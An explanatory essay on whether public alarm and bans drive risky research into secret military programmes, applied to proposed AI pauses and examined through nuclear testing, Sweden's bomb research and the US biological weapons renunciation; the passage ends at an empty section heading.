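# Does public alarm push risky research into classified or defence programmes?

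## The claim and how to test it

Public alarm about a technology is fear or opposition from people outside the leadership of a research programme: the public, the press, legislators, students, or the programme's own staff. Since 1945 people have raised such alarm over nuclear tests, germ weapons, military laboratories on university campuses, research on codes, government data-mining and experiments with dangerous viruses. Sometimes they won a ban or a moratorium (a temporary halt to research, voluntary or imposed). Opponents of loud warnings and strict rules often reply that the work simply continues inside the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, where outsiders cannot see it.

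The argument now comes up whenever someone proposes to stop or slow AI. In September 2026, for instance, Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would forbid anyone to develop AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. Even a critic who doesn't think AI is safe can object that the bill would only change who builds it.

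### Who makes the claim about AI

The strongest version of the claim grants that the technology is dangerous. Governments want powerful technology for war and spying, and a frightening technology may look all the more useful to them. Alarm and regulation constrain companies and universities, which have to worry about customers, students and courts. They constrain soldiers and spies much less, partly because of secrecy and partly because many laws exempt military or intelligence work on national security grounds. So when open work stops, the money and trained people move to military and intelligence agencies or their contractors, where fewer outsiders check the work. A later treaty would also be hard to enforce there, because inspectors would have to look inside secret programmes. If each of these steps is correct, the people who raised the alarm made the world more dangerous even though they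 were right about the danger.

Few people who use the argument set out every step. In the 2023 debate over a pause in AI development, critics expected illegal laboratories to appear in the pausing countries and rent computing power abroad to escape detection. They also expected the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries that had not paused. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, in the magazine Mindplex, gives a blunt popular version, in which research under a Western ban "would simply migrate" to China, rogue states and criminals. The article offers no evidence for this, but it is typical of how people make the argument.

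Other critics talk about incentives. The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, argues in *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply. The group thinks the big powers would not trust each other or open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors, and that each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that a pause is infeasible and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Eli Lifland replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should pause as soon as possible to show China it is serious, try very hard for an international deal, and resume slowly only if the talks fail.

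On online forums about AI risk, some writers fear a secret AI race at home more than one abroad. One argued that if private companies stopped, military AI would become the most advanced within about three years, and a further pause would then need a treaty against secret weapons research. The argument assumed that the military had almost no frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That premise is much weaker now. For fiscal year 2027 the US Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, requested $58.5 billion for AI and command systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). Of that, $46.0 billion was for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for putting frontier models on the department's own platform. Deploying a model is a smaller undertaking than training one, but AI is already moving into defence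 programmes, and the department is seeking a lot of money to expand this even though no pause is in force.

Some campaigners for a pause accept part of the claim. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* concedes that a ban might drive development underground and that a rogue state might then reach superintelligence first. The group replies that governments can track sales of specialised chips, that data centres are hard to hide, and that a ban would remove the business incentive. These are decent answers to the risk of a hidden laboratory or a small hostile state, but weaker answers to the risk that the government that imposed the pause keeps developing AI in secret. That government would be tracking its own chips, and it has military reasons to build AI that don't depend on customers.

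A milder version of the claim is that stricter rules on what journals accept would create a "black market" for risky research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considers this possibility in *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) and thinks it unlikely, because most people able to do the work are in universities and companies where careers depend on recognised publications. That is a good reason to expect little underground research by academics, but it does not apply to weapons laboratories, where scientists can earn a salary and promotion without publishing openly.

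Two related arguments should be kept separate from this claim. One is that frightening talk invites governments to nationalise AI. The other is about enforcement. When public figures called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence, the policy writer Dean Ball objected that without global coordination somebody would build it anyway, and that coordination strong enough to prevent this would be worse. *New Statement Calls for Not Building Superintelligence* gives his exchange with the statement's defenders. Evidence about secret programmes has no bearing on his second objection, which assumes the ban works.

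### Four things under one name

People who say that a backlash "drives research underground" may have any of four different events in mind. The examples here are invented.

- Displacement: work stopped in the open continues in a defence channel because it was stopped. Protesters close a university's virus laboratory, and its team resumes the same experiments at an army institute.
- Attraction: warnings or bans persuade a state or group to start work it had not planned. A general reads that swarms of small drones could destroy an army, and orders a swarm.
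- Concealment: officials hide an existing state programme more deeply after criticism. An intelligence agency renames its face-recognition project after a hostile hearing and moves the money into a secret budget.
- Replacement: one supplier withdraws and the state gets the same work from another. A software firm drops a military contract because its staff object, and the ministry hires a competitor.

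Read strictly, the claim asserts only displacement. Attraction would also count against the people who raised the alarm, but it can happen without any research stopping. With concealment, the state already had the work, and the critics could no longer see it. With replacement, the work was in a defence channel from the start.

The four are easy to confuse because, ten years on, each looks like a protest followed by a secret programme, so the order of events does little to tell them apart. Foreign competition adds to the confusion. If a Chinese laboratory carries on exactly as it would have done without an American pause, that is not an example of any of the four, because no research has moved. It may still be a good reason to reject a pause, because the pausing country loses its lead.

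### How research and budgets become secret

Classified research is research whose content the state restricts by law to people with a security clearance. In the United States the main rules come from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), and they were still in force in 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post from the government office that oversees classification. Under the order an official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

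1. The official has the authority to do so, which comes from the president or through a written delegation.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into a listed category. The categories include weapons systems, cryptology, weaknesses in infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
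4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

The condition about ownership and control matters most for the displacement claim. Under this order, a company's research becomes eligible for classification only once the company does it for the government or the government gains control of the results, so an official's alarm alone cannot make self-funded research secret. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. After that, the process is largely routine, because staff who follow an agency's classification guide can mark new documents without a fresh decision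 by a senior official. If a team joins a programme that already has a guide, much of its work may be secret from the first day.

The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and from classifying anything to hide a violation of law or spare an agency embarrassment. It therefore forbids concealing research purely to escape criticism, but outsiders can rarely test the reason an official gives.

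The official who classifies a document normally sets a date for its secrecy to end, often after 10 years and in sensitive cases after up to 25, with extensions possible. Historians can therefore read many files on programmes of the 1960s, while the files on a programme that began in 2020 may stay closed until the 2040s. This makes a lack of visible displacement weaker evidence against the claim in a recent case than in an old one.

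Budgets give little help in testing the claim. A 2007 law requires the US Director of National Intelligence to publish one total for the National Intelligence Program after each fiscal year, according to *IC Budget* on the website of the director's office (ODNI). This programme pays for the whole of the CIA and for strategic intelligence at agencies such as the NSA, which handles signals intelligence. The separate Military Intelligence Program covers needs specific to the defence department (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The national total for fiscal 2025 was $73.3 billion (ODNI, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025). The military total for fiscal 2026 was $30.9 billion, and the department kept all other figures and programme details classified (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026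 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026).

A cancelled $50 million project would be less than a thousandth of the published national total, so no one could tell from that figure whether an intelligence agency had taken it over. The limited evidence about displacement comes from declassified files, leaks, official inquiries and the careers of the people involved.

### Five questions for any case

Five questions help to tell displacement from its lookalikes.

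1. Did the state programme exist before the alarm? If it did, the alarm cannot have created it, though it may have enlarged or hidden it.
2. Did the same people, money or projects move? A transferred contract or a scientist with a new employer is direct evidence. A similar programme somewhere else is only suggestive.
3. Was the new home more secret? Much military research is unclassified, and a laboratory that changes its sponsor but goes on publishing has lost little outside scrutiny.
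4. What is the counterfactual, that is, what would have happened without the public alarm? Nobody can observe this. The nearest substitutes are plans that officials wrote before the protest began, and states that faced no protest.
5. Did the total amount of work rise or fall? A real transfer can still be a small remnant of what stopped.

People who cite history against AI warnings tend not to ask whether the weapon would have been built without the public alarm. Most of the disagreement should be about that question. If a government had already decided to build a weapon, it would have done so even if the critics had kept quiet, so they did not cause it.

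### When alarm raises the total risk

Even if public alarm pushed some research into classified or defence programmes, that would not show that the alarm backfired. Whether it did depends on how much work moved and how much more dangerous that work became, and the exact condition can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

Suppose alarm stops some quantity of open work, and count each unit of it (a project, say, or a year of one researcher's time) as carrying a risk of 1. Let d be the displacement ratio, the share of the stopped work that reappears in a defence channel. Let a be the new secret work that the alarm attracts, again as a share of the work stopped. Let h be the risk of a unit of secret work relative to a unit of open work. For each unit stopped, the world loses a risk of 1 and gains a risk of (d + a) × h. Alarm therefore raises total risk only if

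(d + a) × h > 1.

Suppose public alarm stops 100 units of open research, each with a risk of 1. If 20 units resume in secret at three times the risk, and the alarm attracts no new work, total risk falls from 100 to 20 × 3 = 60. The alarm has cut risk by 40 per cent, even though some research continued in secret and became more dangerous there. If the alarm had also attracted 15 new units of equally risky secret work, the total would have been 35 × 3 = 105, slightly more than with no alarm.

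Nobody has measured h, so the rule is most useful for working out how much riskier secret work must be than open work, for an assumed h, before the alarm does harm. If a tenth of the stopped work reappears in secret and the alarm attracts no other secret work, secret work must be more than ten times as risky. If half reappears, it must be more than twice as risky. If all of it reappears, any increase in risk is enough. People who make the claim tend to have this last case in mind.

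There are reasons to think h is above 1, at least for AI. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that in a secret project to build AGI (AI as good as the best people at every cognitive task), a few dozen people would judge whether the newest systems could be trusted, and a similarly small group would decide which warnings to heed. The group estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety. That is a guess about attention, though, and ten times as many reviewers would not necessarily cut the risk to a tenth. The essay also points out that the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Secrecy of that kind reduces oversight at home without keeping the work from a rival.

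One argument for a lower h is that isolated teams cannot build on each other's results, so a field that goes underground may advance more slowly. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes the related point that a respected journal gives dangerous work readers and credibility, while rejected work gets little attention. Both effects probably matter more for a technique that anyone can copy than for one that needs a large state budget.

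The rule can also mislead because it treats all units as equally dangerous. A military takes over the projects it wants, not a random fifth of the field. Suppose that 20 of the 100 units carried 80 of the 100 points of risk, and that exactly those 20 moved and became three times as dangerous. The total would then rise from 100 to 240. The displacement ratio should therefore weight projects by their danger wherever the evidence allows, since a simple count of laboratories or dollars can make the alarm look more beneficial than it was.

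The formula leaves out concealment, because concealment changes the danger of work that was already secret. If the state already had 50 secret units, and deeper hiding raised the risk of each from 3 to 3.5, that would add 25 to the 60 in the first example. The formula also leaves out delay, so twenty units that reappear after a decade count the same as twenty that reappear within a week, although ten years may be long enough to develop a vaccine or negotiate a treaty.

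Another limitation is that the rule counts only risk. Stopped research might have cured a disease or exposed a flaw in a widely used code, so a halt that lowers the danger can still do more harm than good. Moving a project into a classified programme also reduces public knowledge, because outside scientists can no longer repeat its experiments and voters may not learn that there was anything to decide.

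## Nuclear testing after the fallout protests, and Sweden's bomb research

Nuclear weapons are a good first case because historians have had decades to read the files. The early history fits poorly with the claim that public alarm pushes research into classified or defence programmes. Physicists began hiding their work on the atom in 1939 and 1940, without public protest against it or government orders to keep it secret.

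### Physicists withhold their results, 1939 to 1942

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. He had feared such a discovery for five years. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and somebody might build a bomb. Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their measurements privately and to publish nothing that would help Germany.

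The historian Spencer Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructed the attempt from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, first answered "Nuts!" but agreed to delay a paper when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Senior British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Its members thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that everyone would keep the pact. A mistaken American news report had also made them think the results were already leaking. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons.

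Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments. Weart credits the openly published French paper with starting official research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's career for lessons about dangerous technology, came to much the same view, according to *New report* (2015), a summary by MIRI, which published her study.

Szilard tried again in 1940, pressing the US government's uranium committee for secrecy. An admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves, and they did. Szilard held back a paper on how to make a reactor work. Fermi lost his temper over a similar request but eventually withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it useful in reactors. German physicists later got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, a rare form of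 water that they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war. Grace more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it was so far behind for other reasons that this may have mattered little. By the summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded American journals, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them.

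Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research begin again. The letter may not have mattered much, which weakens the story as evidence that secrecy backfires. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, it is unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. It is also unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*.

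Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. *Bomb geographies* (Högselius and Klüppelberg) traces the Kremlin's greater interest to such intelligence, which began to arrive soon after the German invasion of June 1941. Soviet physicists did not need missing papers to think of a bomb. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) had urged military work on atomic energy that February, relying on research mostly published abroad. A later Soviet appeal drew on the fact that the West had withheld papers.

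None of this is displacement, since nobody had stopped any research. The possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, but the secrecy came from the private fear of a few specialists. Some of them also deliberately tried to attract government involvement. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that nuclear weapons were feasible, and a government committee followed. Grace does not think the committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme, so the warning seems to have achieved fairly little by itself.

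### The fallout protests and the 1963 treaty

Large-scale public alarm came later, with the hydrogen bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded one, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat. The 23 men aboard fell ill, and one died that September.

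The argument soon turned to smaller doses that reached far more people. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, behaves like calcium in the body, so it passes from grass through cows' milk into children's bones. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's bombs, had begun a secret survey of strontium in human bones in 1953. From 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis ran a public survey, which eventually collected hundreds of thousands of milk teeth and found that strontium levels were rising. The chemist Linus Pauling gathered more than 9,000 scientists' signatures on a petition to end testing, which he gave to the United Nations in January 1958. Public alarm brought research into the open, at least on the health effects of fallout.

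The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that November, and the moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961. It was incomplete, because Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, secretly ran several dozen experiments during the pause in which bomb assemblies released almost no nuclear energy. Both superpowers tested heavily in 1962. In August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space but allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders.

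Underground tests stayed legal largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Seismologists of the time had trouble telling a small buried explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, also made their support for the treaty in the Senate conditional on a vigorous programme of underground tests, and President Kennedy agreed.

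The test counts show the result. They leave out 24 tests that the United States carried out jointly with Britain.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to the end of 1962 | about 300 | 221 |
| Tests from 1963 until testing ended (1992 and 1990) | about 730 | 494 |
| Total | 1,030 | 715 |
| Of these, in the air, under water or in space | 215 | 219 |
| Of these, underground | 815 | 496 |

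The United States averaged about 17 nuclear tests a year up to 1962 and about 24 a year afterwards. The Soviet averages were about 16 and 18. Both countries had long pauses and sudden bursts of testing, but neither country's average fell. The average dose that people worldwide received from fallout, however, peaked around 1963 and had dropped by more than 90% by the end of the century, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

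Underground tests were also easier to hide. On 7 December 1993 the US energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary (1993), said in *Openness* that the Cold War was over and that her department would start to come clean. *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1993) reports that she disclosed 204 secret underground tests from 1963 to 1990, 36 of which had accidentally released radioactive particles into the atmosphere. The 204 tests were about a fifth of all American tests. Outside researchers had already detected 111 of them through seismic monitoring and other means, but the other 93 had stayed secret. An earlier official list, *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, included every test before the treaty but omitted some of the later underground ones.

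O'Leary said the main reason for the concealment was to keep the tests secret from Moscow, according to The Independent's *Secret US nuclear tests*. Her explanation deserves some suspicion, because officials would rather blame a foreign rival than admit to hiding things from their own voters. But it is plausible, because the government announced the other four-fifths of its tests, which it would hardly have done if it had mainly wanted to avoid protests at home.

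### Did the protests drive testing into secrecy?

The American weapons programme was more than a decade old when Bravo exploded, so the protests did not create it. The same laboratories kept designing bombs for the same agency, and tested them in shafts and tunnels under the Nevada desert. None of this had been civilian research, so the protests did not displace research into the military in the strict sense. They could still have led the programme to conceal more of its work.

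It is less certain what would have happened without the protests. Both governments would probably have tested about as often, but done much more of it in the air. American engineers had carried out their first fully contained underground test in 1957, so the technique predated the treaty. The best evidence that the ban itself increased underground testing is the Joint Chiefs' condition, which committed Kennedy to a programme he might otherwise have let shrink. But the Joint Chiefs wanted tests anyway, and the treaty only gave them something to bargain with.

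Whether the alarm backfired depends on which danger one counts. For parents in St Louis who worried about strontium in milk, the treaty removed most of the new risk, so the displacement ratio for fallout would be close to zero. The ratio for weapons development would be at least one, because underground tests fully replaced those that had stopped in the air. Campaigners who had hoped to end the arms race also lost their most visible grievance when the superpowers stopped testing in the air. Protests against testing then faded, while underground tests continued for almost thirty years.

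### Sweden argues about a bomb it doesn't have

Sweden is a better test of the claim than either superpower, because Swedes argued about a bomb before they had one and their parliament voted on the research. The historian Thomas Jonter (2001) reconstructed this research in *Sweden and the Bomb* from the declassified files of the Swedish National Defence Research Institute (FOA). In August 1945, when FOA was four months old, the military asked it what was known about the atomic bomb. By 1948 it had a first estimate of the cost of a Swedish bomb. It worked closely with AB Atomenergi, a government-controlled company founded in 1947 to develop civilian nuclear power. The two planned for reactors that could supply electricity and, if the politicians wished, plutonium for weapons. In 1955 FOA concluded that a Swedish bomb was technically possible once the country had the plutonium, and estimated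 that the whole project would take eight to ten years, or perhaps two years less if rushed.

This stayed within a small circle of politicians, officers and scientists until 1954, when the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for Swedish nuclear weapons. The Conservatives soon backed him, but the governing Social Democrats split. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had studied physics at university, favoured a bomb well into the 1950s, while the party's women's federation, under Inga Thorsson, was strongly against it. At a party board meeting in February 1956, Thorsson said her federation would oppose the weapons in public. The board put off its decision until 1958, and Thorsson and another member, the cabinet minister Ulla Lindström, walked out.

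*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) describes how the opposition grew beyond the party. In 1958 twenty-one well-known writers, academics and church leaders signed a petition that became the basis of a national campaign. The campaign barred communists from speaking for it or holding prominent positions, so that opponents could not discredit it. Unions, churches and temperance societies joined in, and newspapers and magazines printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. Support for nuclear weapons fell from 40 per cent of Swedes in 1957 to 17 per cent in 1965, while opposition rose from 36 per cent to 69 per cent.

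FOA prepared for either answer by completing two plans in July 1958. The "device programme" would produce the knowledge to build a bomb, with a finished prototype in 1966. The "protection programme" would study how to defend Sweden against other countries' bombs. The government recommended the second, saying it was too early for a final decision, and parliament agreed that month. The government could then tell opponents of the bomb that nobody was designing one, while supporters could hope the research would keep the option open.

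### What "protection research" covered

The two plans were fairly close in size. FOA estimated that the device programme would need 395 people and about 120 million kronor, and the protection programme 283 people and 100 million. Much of the protection work was really about protection, such as studies of shock waves and of how to clean up radioactive dust. But learning what an enemy's bomb can do also means learning a good deal about how bombs work. The bill that parliament passed ruled out only research aimed directly at designing a weapon, and a Social Democratic committee admitted in 1959 that nobody could draw a clear line between protection and design.

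The government tried to restrict nuclear weapons research at FOA, the defence research institute. In 1960 the defence minister, Sven Andersson, refused FOA 5.6 million kronor for basic information on bomb design. A directive that year forbade FOA to do research meant to produce technical or economic information for making or testing nuclear weapons. Yet in the spring and summer of 1960 AB Atomenergi completed studies that FOA had ordered in September 1959 on how to produce weapons-grade plutonium in Sweden. The studies included detailed costs and staffing for a plutonium factory. FOA also gave the aircraft maker Saab the outer dimensions of a 50-kiloton bomb for use in missile studies, and told the head of the army how small an atomic artillery shell could be.

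The directive left a large gap because it bound FOA but not the Supreme Commander. In 1962 a group working for him proposed that Sweden prepare step by step for an arsenal of 100 nuclear weapons, with FOA closely involved in the study. From the next budget year the government left the ban on design information out of its instructions. Nobody knows exactly why. Jonter's explanation is that ministers wanted the information but did not dare ask parliament for a wider programme, because opposition had grown and parliament would very likely have refused.

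The public heard little of this until 1985, when the journalist Christer Larsson published a series in the magazine *Ny Teknik*. He alleged that a small circle of ministers, officers and researchers had deceived parliament, the voters and part of the government, and that in 1965 Sweden had been six months from a bomb. The government appointed Olof Forssberg, a senior lawyer at the defence ministry, to investigate. In 1987 Forssberg rejected nearly all of Larsson's account and found that FOA had always obeyed its instructions. But he confirmed that, until 1968, an important secondary aim of the research had been to keep Sweden free to build its own weapons. The papers behind his inquiry stayed secret until 1995.

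Jonter, who had access to those papers, takes a position between the two. He thinks Larsson exaggerated, because Parliament never banned every kind of preparation, its defence committee had the right to see the secret information, and Sweden still lacked the plants it would have needed to build a bomb in six months. But Jonter also finds that FOA went beyond its instructions on a few occasions between 1958 and 1962, most clearly in the plutonium studies. In his later article he calls protection research, for practical purposes, "a cover" for continued technical preparations. Anders Fröman, a former FOA researcher who helped to declassify the documents, disagreed. Jonter seems to be right, given the evidence of the 1960 studies.

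Opposition did lead to concealment. In 1958 the Swedish government could not get its own party to accept an openly weapon-directed programme, so some of the work went ahead under a milder name. This is a real example for people who think protest only leads officials to use euphemisms.

### Why Sweden still ended without a bomb

Calculations and drawings were far easier to hide under the label than factories. FOA's 1955 study estimated that one bomb would contain 6 kilograms of plutonium. In the 1960s FOA had about 600 grams, a tenth of that, and by its own criteria the material was not weapons-grade. To get more, it needed a suitable reactor, tons of heavy water not subject to foreign inspection, and a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, which Sweden never built.

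American policy also complicated the 1962 group's plan to get plutonium from the Marviken reactor. The United States cut the price of enriched uranium in the late 1950s and sold it only to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. Sweden's civilian planners wanted this cheap fuel for Marviken. In a memorandum, the defence staff considered switching the reactor back to natural uranium later, but warned that this would be slow and expensive and that Sweden could hardly conceal it. Jonter thinks the staff feared Washington's reaction and that of critics at home, who would have seen at once that this was more than protection research. Here public suspicion made secret work harder, an effect that people tend to leave out when they predict that alarm will push research into secret programmes.

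Support inside the military was also weakening. The army and navy expected the air force to get most of the nuclear money, and the air force worried about paying for its new fighter aircraft. In 1965 the commander-in-chief asked only for money to continue nuclear research and preparations, and no longer for the weapons themselves. In its 1966 budget, the government turned down the preparations and granted 3 million of the 6 million kronor requested, only for other kinds of defence research. Jonter treats this decision as the practical end of the bomb plans. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons in August 1968, and by 1972 FOA had shut down and decontaminated its plutonium laboratory.

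*The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) lists rising public opposition as one of several reasons Sweden gave up the bomb, along with the conflict with civilian nuclear power, American pressure and stronger international norms against new nuclear states. The Polish research centre OSW (2026) adds the cost of paying for nuclear and large conventional forces at once, and states that Sweden secretly received American security assurances in the 1960s. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever communicated such a promise, although Swedish commanders seem to have believed they had American protection. Whether or not the promise was made, belief in that protection made the bomb easier to give up.

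The opposition probably mattered most because it delayed the decision. In 1958 the prime minister's doubts were recent, the commander-in-chief wanted the weapons, and the latest poll had more Swedes for them than against. Without the revolt in the governing party, parliament might well have approved the device programme that year. Over the several years of delay that followed, American uranium prices, the disarmament talks and quarrels between the armed services weakened the case for the bomb. Israel is a suggestive comparison. Its leaders also planned a heavy-water reactor, and agreed in 1959 to buy the water from Norway, with far less public argument about what it was for. Israel got the bomb, but it also faced a much more immediate threat, so the comparison can't settle how much the Swedish protests mattered.

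The Swedish programme was nine years old when the public debate began, so alarm did not create it. After the 1958 vote, the work stayed with the same institute and the same company. Design research had been secret from the start, but after the vote the official description of it was also misleading. It is hard to say how much of the refused device programme continued under the protection label, because no one has separated the design work from the genuine protection work. The two plans give a rough upper limit. Even if everyone in the protection programme had secretly worked on a bomb, that would have been 72 per cent of the staff planned for the device programme, and the true share must have been well below this.

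Starting in 1968, FOA moved staff and equipment from nuclear weapons to materials research, and its remaining nuclear research shrank sharply. Many of its weapons researchers began working on disarmament, and in 1983 FOA's experts helped to draft the nuclear test ban that Sweden proposed at the disarmament talks in Geneva.

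## Biological weapons programmes before and after 1969

Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins (poisons that organisms make), to kill or sicken people, animals or crops. In November 1969, after more than a year of growing public alarm, the United States gave them up. Within a few years the Soviet Union, where nobody could protest, was building the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The dates and motives make it difficult to show that Western alarm led to the Soviet programme.

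### A weapons programme under a civilian agency

In April 1942 Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, asked President Roosevelt to approve secret work on germ warfare. Stimson wrote that the general staff wanted a civilian agency to run it, partly to keep the public from worrying that the War Department might attack with germs. The U.S. Army (2009) quoted his memorandum in a history written in 1977 and released three decades later after a records request. Roosevelt agreed, and the programme began under the Federal Security Agency, a civilian body. Fear of public alarm thus helped put military research under a civilian agency, the reverse of what the displacement claim predicts.

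The Army took full charge of the US programme in 1944. At its wartime peak the programme had 3,900 people, nearly all of them in uniform, and its main laboratory was Camp Detrick in Maryland, later Fort Detrick. Americans first heard of it from a press release in January 1946. By the mid-1960s a plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas was producing germs for weapons. Spending on the secret programme was already falling when the public turned against it. It fell from $38 million in fiscal 1966 to $31 million in fiscal 1969, which the Army attributed to the cost of the Vietnam War and to disarmament efforts at the United Nations.

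### Dead sheep and leaking gas

Most of the alarm was about chemical weapons. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Skull Valley, Utah, shortly after an aircraft sprayed nerve agent in a test at the Army's neighbouring Dugway Proving Ground. An NPR history carried by LAist puts the deaths at 3,000, while Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, in a study for the National Defense University, put the number killed or injured at more than 6,000. The Army paid the ranchers without accepting blame.

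In February 1969 the television network NBC broadcast a documentary on chemical and biological warfare. Richard McCarthy, a congressman from New York, saw it and began to press the Army for answers. That May, House members held hearings on an Army plan to carry old gas weapons across the country by train and sink them in the Atlantic. In July, news broke that a nerve-agent leak had exposed 23 American soldiers and a civilian on Okinawa. Meanwhile, critics at home and abroad were attacking the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had encouraged over 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012).

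In April 1969, amid the public anger, defence secretary Melvin Laird wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that he was worried about the weapons programmes and how they looked to the public. He asked for a review, which Kissinger ordered in May.

In December 1966 President Johnson's science adviser, Donald Hornig, recommended that the United States promise never to use biological weapons first. Johnson did nothing. Three years later President Nixon went much further than Hornig had asked. The comparison is imperfect because the president and his staff had changed, but it suggests that expert advice alone hadn't been enough.

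### What Nixon gave up, and why

In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Tucker reconstructed the review from declassified papers. Officials doubted the weapons had much military use, because germs act slowly and commanders can't predict or control their effects. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also feared an American arsenal would encourage other countries to build their own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option, but Laird did not back them.

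On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced lethal biological weapons and every other method of biological warfare. He ordered the Defense Department to plan the disposal of its biological stocks and limited biological research to defence, such as vaccines and safety measures. For chemical weapons, the kind that had killed the sheep, he promised only not to use them first, so they stayed in the arsenal.

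That outcome is hard to explain simply as Nixon giving in to protesters. In *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, Tucker doubted that the sheep deaths explain the decision, since a chemical caused them. He thought it more plausible that planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" and that Nixon wanted to calm criticism over Vietnam. Tucker added that secret American trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. He read the official claim that they had little military value as partly an attempt to mislead other countries and put them off such weapons.

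Meselson had been arguing against cheap biological weapons from inside the government since 1963. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick as a consultant with a Top Secret clearance, where a colonel told him the Army made anthrax because it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that a very cheap weapon of mass killing was the last thing the richest country should want to bring into the world. He knew Kissinger from Harvard, ran into him at Boston airport after the 1968 election, and offered to write him some papers.

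The November announcement left the status of toxins open. Kissinger's office gave Nixon three choices: renounce all toxins, renounce only those produced by living organisms, or keep them all. Kissinger recommended the second. Meselson's paper for Kissinger covered the military side but also borrowed a line from a Washington Post editorial writer, who had asked how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. According to Meselson, Kissinger later told him that the passage on the president's credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon. On 14 February 1970 the White House renounced all toxins, regardless of how they were made.

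Meselson naturally gives his own paper a large role, and he relies on what Kissinger told him. But his account is plausible, and it suggests that public alarm and private advice worked together. The press and Congress made the weapons embarrassing, which allowed officials who already thought them useless to get rid of them. It would probably have been much harder to eliminate a weapon that the armed forces wanted, as the continuing underground nuclear tests had shown.

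### Where the people and the money went

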